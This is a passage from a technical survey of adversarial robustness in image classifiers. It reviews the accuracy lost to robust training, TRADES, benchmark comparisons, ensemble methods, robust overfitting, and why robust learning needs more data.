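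This is an upper limit on the accuracy lost, so it does not show that robustness must always reduce accuracy greatly. Morris and colleagues give examples which indicate that the two rates cannot be improved, so in some problems the best robust boundary does move that far. Their result is also compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. The strong feature there takes only two values, so the data have no continuous density and the new theorem does not apply. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible one would not remove the loss in that problem. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, unlike their own, but only the comparison of training methods by Tsipras and colleagues is restricted to linear ones.

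For photographs, the new bound is too loose to be informative. In the smooth case, the constant $C_1$ grows in proportion to the number of input values if the other properties of the data stay fixed. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, their product is about 96, while two pictures can be at most 1 apart in the maximum norm. The bound would be informative only if the remaining factor, which nobody has measured, were below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also extend the theorem to finite data, but that version requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. Even with $C = 1.5$, and ignoring constant factors, that is more than $10^{6{,}900}$ pictures for CIFAR-10.

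## How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose

Fragile patterns and overlapping classes explain why robust training should reduce clean accuracy somewhat, but the theory gives no usable figure for photographs. Published measurements vary widely. Much of the variation comes from how much robustness researchers trained for and which standard network they used for comparison.

### Choosing how much to give up

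Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the first choice into a single number in a training method called TRADES. They begin with the robust error, the share of examples that the network gets wrong under attack, and split it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

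The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the network mislabels without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it labels correctly but that are close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to flip the label. In an example from the paper, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every time the input grows by $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has a natural error of 0, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

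The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second is large if some permitted change to the picture changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. Plain adversarial training has only one term, the loss on the altered picture. The coefficient $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the weight of the second term. PGD searches for the permitted change that causes the most disagreement between the two predictions, starting from a tiny random offset because the disagreement has zero gradient at the original picture.

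Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\beta$ and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As $\beta$ rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robustness. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. On handwritten digits, an easier problem, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

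The main TRADES results come from a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is 10 times the usual width. With standard training, its clean accuracy was 95.29%. With TRADES at $\beta = 1$, it scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under attack, and at $\beta = 6$ it scored 84.92% and 56.61%. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 therefore added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same attack, so TRADES with $\beta = 1$ beat plain adversarial training on both measures.

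These figures date from 2019, before AutoAttack, and later networks do much better. The effect of $\beta$ has also changed. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES to train vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Their training set included 50 million generated images. With $\beta = 2$, one of these networks reached 95.21% clean accuracy and 71.22% under AutoAttack. With $\beta = 6$, the figures were 93.07% and 70.69%, so the higher setting lowered clean accuracy by about two points without improving robustness.

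The training budget also affects how much accuracy a robust classifier loses. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) ran plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and then tested every network with AutoAttack.

| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attack of 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, attack of 8/255 |
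|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | 94.67% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 93.22% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 90.91% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | 86.40% | 37.51% |

Classifiers lose little accuracy when they are trained to resist very small changes. Training the wider network at 1/255 lowers its clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises its accuracy under an attack of the same size from 25.18% to 85.66%. At 8/255, the wider network loses 9 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-18 loses 11. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, they lose 18 and 20 points respectively at 8/255. In each comparison, the networks trained with and without this protection had the same design, data and training schedule, which is rarely true of comparisons between published networks.

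### The loss across 186 published networks

The broadest comparison is *VanillaBench*, from July 2026. It covers 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard in four settings, with the leaderboard's usual perturbation budgets: 98 on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, 20 on CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. For each robust network, it subtracts the clean accuracy of a standard, or "vanilla", network (one without adversarial training) from that of the robust network. The table gives the average loss in percentage points against four of the possible reference networks.

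| Setting | Average clean accuracy of the robust networks | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design | Loss against the median standard model | Loss against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 11.41 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.11 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 24.34 | 29.47 |
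| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 9.48 | 17.88 |

The best and median models come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The best CIFAR-10 model there scores 99.50%, while a typical WideResNet scores about 96%. A company that can choose any classifier loses the larger amount of accuracy, measured against the best model, when it picks a robust one. Part of that loss arises because the best standard models have better designs. Comparing each robust network with a standard network of the same design removes this part and gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

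On ImageNet, the measured loss in accuracy depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The most robust model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best standard model (91.0%), but only 3.8 points below the median (82.6%). The median can understate the loss because it includes models that saw only one or a few examples of each class, one of which scores 38.1%. Matching robust and standard models by year changes almost nothing, since the record standard models appeared by 2020 on the two CIFAR datasets and in 2022 on ImageNet.

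The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the maximum norm has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best standard model's clean accuracy. In the Euclidean norm, the most robust network has 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above the standard model it is compared with. But the robust network is a WideResNet-70-16, while the standard model is a WideResNet-40-8, which is shallower and half as wide. Nobody has published the accuracy of a standard WideResNet-70-16, so how much accuracy robustness loses here is unknown.

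### How far to trust these averages

Of the 184 networks that *VanillaBench* could match to a reference by design, 94 have only an approximate match. On CIFAR-10 the approximation makes little difference, as the averages for exact matches are within about half a point of the others.

One of the reference accuracies for CIFAR-100 looks wrong. The most robust network on that dataset, another WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated loss of 20.21 points, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet is unlikely to come so close to 96.08%, the accuracy of the best CIFAR-100 model of any kind, and *VanillaBench* itself lists a WideResNet-28-10 at 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Against that figure, the loss would be about 5.6 points. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high for the networks that *VanillaBench*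 compares. The 14.0-point figure for exact matches is safer, though it covers only ten networks. The loss on CIFAR-100 is still large for basic adversarial training, at 18 to 20 points in Hou and Liu's controlled runs.

Other features of the comparison understate the loss. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the maximum norm trained on additional data, while the standard networks of the same designs mostly trained on the ordinary dataset. Additional data might also improve the standard networks, but the matched comparison doesn't account for this. For ImageNet, some reference models use an older training recipe, although versions with an improved recipe exist.

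All the reference accuracies come from papers and public model collections, so differences in preparation and training add some noise. Rerunning the networks under one protocol would remove it. The CIFAR lists from Papers with Code contain only 20 to 22 models each, so adding or dropping one can shift the median. Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One gives a clean accuracy below 64% for every robust CIFAR-10 network, while the tables give an average of 87.49%. Another gives the ImageNet reference as 93.58%, which is higher than the best model listed. The tables agree with the text and with each other, so their figures are the ones to use.

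### Whether the gap has moved

Robust networks have become more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of networks robust in the maximum norm was 87.14% for those published in 2018, 84.56% in 2020, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, the average rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The best standard ImageNet model improved from 87.54% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap between it and the average robust network shrank from 25 points to less than 14.

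According to *VanillaBench*, the leaderboard's newest entry in July 2026 dated from 2024, and the leader in all four settings was a network treated with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) instead lists the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The MeanSparse leader on CIFAR-10 has the same design and is about 1.6 points more robust, so the disagreement hardly changes the gap.

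Outside the leaderboard, the gap has become smaller. The largest transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, by their own measurement. Its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than the MeanSparse network's, but its clean accuracy is more than two points higher and only 3.7 points below that of the best standard model. The transformer's advantage in clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100, where it scores 82.45% on clean pictures and 44.07% under attack, compared with 75.13% and 44.78% for the leaderboard's most robust network. Since the robust accuracies are nearly equal, at least seven points of that network's loss on CIFAR-100 came from its design and training. The transformer's own remaining loss depends on how accurate the same design would be after standard training on the same generated pictures, which can't be determined from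 these scores.

### Combining a standard and a robust network

Many papers claim a better balance between the two accuracies, but this can mean raising one at the expense of the other, which anyone can do by changing $\beta$. A method reduces the accuracy lost to robustness only if it raises one without lowering the other.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, get a large improvement of the second kind without training anything. They run an accurate standard network and a robust one on the same picture and average the probabilities that the two assign to each class $i$:

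$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They first sharpen the standard network's output until its top class has probability 1. If the robust network ranks a different class highest, that class is chosen only when the robust network gives it a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ above that of the standard network's top class. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required lead is two thirds. Below $\alpha = 0.5$, it would exceed 1, the largest possible lead, so an attacker would only need to fool the standard network.

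Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the standard network gives "dog" a probability of 1. The robust network gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.43, so the attack fails. Now take an unaltered picture of a cat that the robust network gets wrong, with 0.50 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat". The standard network gives "cat" a probability of 1, so the mixture classifies the picture correctly, with 0.64 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog".

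The method depends on Bai and colleagues' finding that many robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard networks lack this property, and under attack they are often almost certain of their wrong answers. Bai and colleagues widen the gap between the robust network's confident and less confident predictions with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers and doesn't change which class the network chooses. An efficient search then finds the numbers that give the highest clean accuracy at a chosen level of robustness.

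On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network of the time and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The sharpened output has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with both AutoAttack and attacks they had adapted to get around this. In *VanillaBench*, a mixture of this type loses the least accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network in the maximum norm, scoring 4.27 points below the best standard model.

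Most of the gain is therefore real, but some of the loss remains. When the robust network is right by only a small margin, an attacker can now change the mixture's answer by fooling the standard network. The standard network also cannot correct the robust network's confident mistakes on ordinary images. The user has to run both networks for every image. Changing $\alpha$ after training trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, as changing $\beta$ does during training.

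### Changing how one network trains

Other methods try to balance accuracy and robustness better within a single network. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training pictures close to the decision boundary, defined as those that the network labels correctly but that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual budget. When they varied how strongly adversarial training perturbed these pictures, the final robustness hardly changed, but a suitable perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbation of all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. They concluded that full-strength attacks on the boundary pictures complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

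Their method therefore attacks the boundary pictures with a smaller, fixed budget. It also makes two variants of each training picture with routine distortions, attacks both, and blends the results into one picture. An added loss term penalizes the network when its prediction on this picture differs from the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked variants. This pushes the network toward predictions that change gradually as the picture changes, as long as the label stays the same.

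With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under plain adversarial training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. These are averages of three runs, and the gains are larger than the variation between runs, so the method does improve the trade-off slightly. Hou and Liu measured 95.09% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-18, still more than 11 points above the improved network. With the wider network on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy did not rise (59.95% with plain adversarial training, 59.89% with the method), and robust accuracy rose by half a point.

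Progress on small networks has generally been slow. Wang and colleagues compared a stronger version of their method with 11 earlier ones on a variant of ResNet-18. Their method had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 51.65%, with a clean accuracy of 82.76%. Plain adversarial training combined with weight averaging, a 2018 technique that averages the network's parameters over the course of training, reached 49.89% and 83.50%. Eight years of work therefore raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.74 points. The method with the highest clean accuracy in the comparison, 85.50%, had the lowest robust accuracy, 37.20%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component that raises the robust accuracy of existing networks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

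Hou and Liu train a single network to handle a range of budgets. The network takes the budget as an extra input, and a small attached network uses it to rescale and shift the main network's internal signals. This adds 4.6% to the parameter count. During training, the budget varies randomly between 0 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. Their main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD at 8/255. Plain adversarial training at 8/255 scores 84.07% and 43.10%, so the new network appears to recover nearly all of the lost clean accuracy.

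But no single setting of the network achieves both numbers. When the user sets the budget to 0, clean accuracy is 93.85% and accuracy under the 8/255 attack is 11.68%. At a budget of 8/255, the figures are 87.44% and 45.16%. To get the better figure each time, the user would have to know in advance whether someone had attacked the picture and how strongly. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their network needs this information and leave unknown budgets to future work. Their network gives users a convenient way to move between clean and robust accuracy after training, without keeping a separate network for each budget.

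The 8/255 setting still seems better than plain adversarial training on both measures, by 3.4 and 2.1 points, but it does worse under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the new network's accuracy is 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for plain adversarial training. With the wider design, it is 24.47% compared with 37.51%. The paper's text nevertheless describes the network as matching or surpassing the best baseline at every budget and under every attack. The baseline is also weak, since Wang and colleagues got 46.74% under AutoAttack with the same design and basic method when they kept the most robust version of the network from each training run.

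## Why robust training needs more data

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better on their training pictures than on new ones, as Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. One explanation is that the training sets are too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the same gap. Accuracy was 47% on attacked test pictures and about 50 points higher on attacked training pictures. They also proved that, in a simple classification problem, learning a robust classifier requires many more examples than learning an accurate one.

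### Two overlapping clouds of points

As in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Its $d$ features all have normally distributed noise:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

The learner is not given $\theta^*$, the mean of class +1. The entries of $\theta^*$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each feature can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

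Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single training example is enough for at least 99% clean accuracy, with high probability. If $d = 3{,}072$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma = 4.5$, a classifier trained on one example has the wrong sign on about 41% of its weights. But the classifier adds up 3,072 products, and most of the errors cancel. The score in favour of the correct label averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,150, so the classifier is right about 99.6% of the time.

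An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower this score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The noise in the weights does not cancel when their absolute values are summed, and it raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 3.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can lower every score by about 5,650, which cuts accuracy to about 1%. A classifier with the true $\theta^*$ as its weights would lose only 1,536 points and would almost never be wrong. Averaging 14 examples is enough to give 99.8% accuracy under this attack.

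The extra factor comes from having to estimate each weight fairly well. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it to about the size of the signal takes about $\sigma^2$ examples, which is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the averaging classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

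They also proved that no learning method of any kind can do much better. With fewer than a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, the expected robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier can get by always giving the same answer. In this proof, the entries of $\theta^*$ are themselves random. The training examples give the learner a best estimate $\bar z$ of $\theta^*$, with small entries if there are few examples. If no entry is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. To anyone who has seen only the training examples, the two classes then look the same. This perturbation works against every learner trained on those examples, which is another possible reason why adversarial examples carry over between networks.

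For 3,072 features, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The theorems multiply this number by $\varepsilon^2$ and by unspecified constants, and the lower bound also divides it by a logarithm whose value is about 8, so 55 is not a forecast for CIFAR-10.

### Other kinds of data

The extra factor depends on the distribution of the data. In a second problem, Schmidt and colleagues used features that are always +1 or −1, each of which matches a fixed pattern for its class with probability slightly above one half. As before, one example is enough to train an accurate linear classifier, while training a robust one takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to logarithms, at the budgets that matter for linear classifiers.

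A small non-linear step removes the need for extra training data. The classifier first rounds every feature to +1 or −1, according to its sign. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. On handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed to reach a given accuracy under attack. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where the colour values are not close to two extremes.

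Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of three datasets. For each subset size, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more pictures than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training pictures, including its extra set. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

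### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

A shortage of data can also explain part of the loss of clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. In their setting, the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust, and every training target is exactly right. The learner chooses the rule that fits the training data with the smallest weights in the Euclidean norm. They showed that adding perturbed examples with correct targets can still make this learner worse on ordinary inputs.

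In a version of their three-input example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are (0, 0, 1). These weights leave out the effect of the first input. If that input has an average square of 1, the expected squared error is 1.

Suppose the training set gains a perturbed example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). They give the first two inputs equal weight, although only the first matters. This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second weight wrong by ½. If the average square is 1 for the first input and 9 for the second, the prediction error is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5.

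For the general case, Raghunathan and colleagues split the standard learner's error in the weights into two perpendicular parts. The extra examples remove $v$ and leave $w$. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of the inputs, the reduction in clean error is

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The first term is the benefit of fitting more examples and is never negative. The second can be negative, because errors that used to offset each other no longer do. In the example, the terms are 2.5 and −4, so the error rises by 1.5. The error cannot rise this way if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, meaning the inputs vary equally and independently. It also cannot rise this way once the training examples cover every direction, so the effect disappears with enough data.

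Unlimited data would not help in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, but on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the training set grows. They take this as a sign that the gap might vanish with infinite data, though they could measure the trend only up to the size of the dataset. The gap also need not shrink steadily. They cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues in which, against a weak attacker, it first widens with more data and then closes.

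The remedy they analysed is robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and other groups developed at about the same time. The trainer fits a standard classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones, and then does robust training on both sets. In the regression version, the learner considers only rules that fit the labelled data and whose predictions do not change under any permitted perturbation. Among these, it picks the rule whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard rule's.

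In the three-input example, the first two weights must still add up to 1. But a weight on the second input now changes the predictions a lot, because that input varies widely. The closest rule is therefore (0.9, 0.1, 1), with an error of 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the clean error of this method is never higher than that of the standard rule, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data, and neither assumption holds for photographs.

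### Robust overfitting

Training for longer worsens the effects of having too little data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network on CIFAR-10. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, partway through training, as is usual. Accuracy on PGD-attacked test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, at epoch 200, while the network kept improving on attacked training pictures. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

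Clean test accuracy was 86.1% when robustness peaked and 86.6% at the end, so someone watching only clean accuracy would not have noticed a problem. In standard training, the test loss tends to improve throughout, and the best version of a network usually comes at or near the end. Robust overfitting also appeared with TRADES and on other datasets. Accuracy under attack fell by 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, further training of existing robust networks lowered accuracy under attack by 22.8 points on average, though the scores varied widely from epoch to epoch.

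The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point where it was most robust. This alone accounts for most of the progress that newer training methods seemed to make. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% against a twenty-step PGD attack, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES figure itself depended on stopping early. (They chose the stopping point on the test set, which can flatter a result. But on a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training pictures instead lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.)

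Other common remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping, which gave 53.1% accuracy under attack on the smaller network. Penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0% at the end of training, hiding part of each picture gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of pictures gave 50.9%. Only extra data clearly helped. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures labelled by a standard classifier and also stopped early, accuracy under attack rose to 59.8%.

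### Hard training examples

Some training images contribute more to robust overfitting than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network mislabelled them during training, then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest from adversarial training.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
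|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Discarding a fifth of the data made the network more robust if the discarded examples were the hardest ones, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Hard pictures lie close to the decision boundary, where an attack has a larger effect on training. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability given to the wrong class. An attack that lowers a score of 4 by 1 raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.05, while the same reduction from a score of 0.5 raises it from 0.38 to 0.62.

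Lee and colleagues found that networks under adversarial training mostly memorise hard pictures. Under attack, a network could correctly label up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest pictures if they were in its training set, but 0% if they were not. In another test, they trained networks only on the 10,000 hardest pictures. Standard training still gave 77.60% accuracy on clean pictures. Adversarial training gave 19.92%, and its accuracy under attack was 8.68%, which is worse than guessing.

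Their theoretical argument is weaker than these experiments. It assumes that hard examples contain only fragile patterns and patterns that the network memorises, which is close to assuming its conclusion that hard examples reduce robustness.

Removing pictures requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off varies with the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the pictures and use label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the given label. The easiest picture gets no smoothing, and harder pictures get more. This method raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and hardly changed clean accuracy, which was 87.13%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all pictures gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, so the gain comes from smoothing the labels of hard pictures more.

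The gain seems to come from more than undoing late overfitting, because the unmodified network scored 56.44% under PGD, close to the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. But when Lee and colleagues added their method to robust self-training, which already uses extra images, robust accuracy rose only from 57.26% to 57.81%.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Robust training needs more examples, but not necessarily more labels. Carmon and colleagues proved this for the two-Gaussian problem. If there are enough labelled examples to train a moderately accurate classifier, it can label the rest. If two thirds of those labels are correct, then when the learner averages the examples multiplied by their labels, the wrong third cancels half of the correct ones. This leaves about a third of $\theta^*$, and the noise largely averages out. A linear classifier depends only on the direction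 of its weights, so the shorter vector works just as well.

Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee for labelled ones, but this factor does not grow with $d$. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also finds that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a Gaussian problem can be almost as easy as standard learning.

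For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Raghunathan and colleagues later compared several training methods with and without these images, for adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
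| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Extra pictures improved both clean and robust accuracy, so they reduced the trade-off between the two. With adversarial training, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 3.4, or to 4.6 if the standard network also gets the extra pictures. The gain in robustness over plain adversarial training is probably smaller than the comparison suggests, because the 45.8% baseline is the original 2017 figure and early stopping alone adds about ten points. Carmon and colleagues used a somewhat stronger PGD attack and measured 62.5% robust accuracy for robust self-training with TRADES, 7.1 points above TRADES alone. That was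 the best published result in 2019, but later networks have surpassed it.

Labels on the extra data add little. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 gave more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

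Suitable photographs are limited in number, so researchers turned to generated ones. In 2023, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Robust Alignment*) trained on pictures from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used a synthetic training set 600 times as large as the set that Carmon and colleagues had added. Their network's robust accuracy was 11.5 points above the 2019 result, on a stricter test. The increase also comes from a larger network and longer training, and depends partly on how realistic the generated pictures are.

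### Large datasets without adversarial training

More data does not help against PGD if the training objective does not account for attacks. In the standard self-training experiment above, adding half a million images raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, but accuracy under attack stayed near zero.

Larger datasets do help with less targeted changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured how often a model misclassified an altered ImageNet picture after classifying the original correctly. Three of their six types of test are designed to confuse a classifier, two by overlaying geometric masks and one by manipulating objects. The other three use random perturbations, common corruptions of photographs, and artistic renderings of the same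 kinds of object. None of the tests uses the model's gradients or limits the size of the change, so the results are not comparable with accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

On average, models trained on ten times as much data had a failure rate 3.16 percentage points lower. The fitted line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so even this modest slope overstates the effect of data alone.

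The choice of pictures seems to matter as well. A model from the DINOv2 family, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close to that rate with about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, failed more often than expected from the size of their training sets. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that low-quality data is the reason, but the families also differ in design and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of quality. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

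## High-dimensional inputs and the size of the model

In the classification problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of input values. Other researchers go further and argue that in high-dimensional spaces almost every input lies close to one the classifier gets wrong, so any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, however much data it trained on.

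### Errors on a sphere

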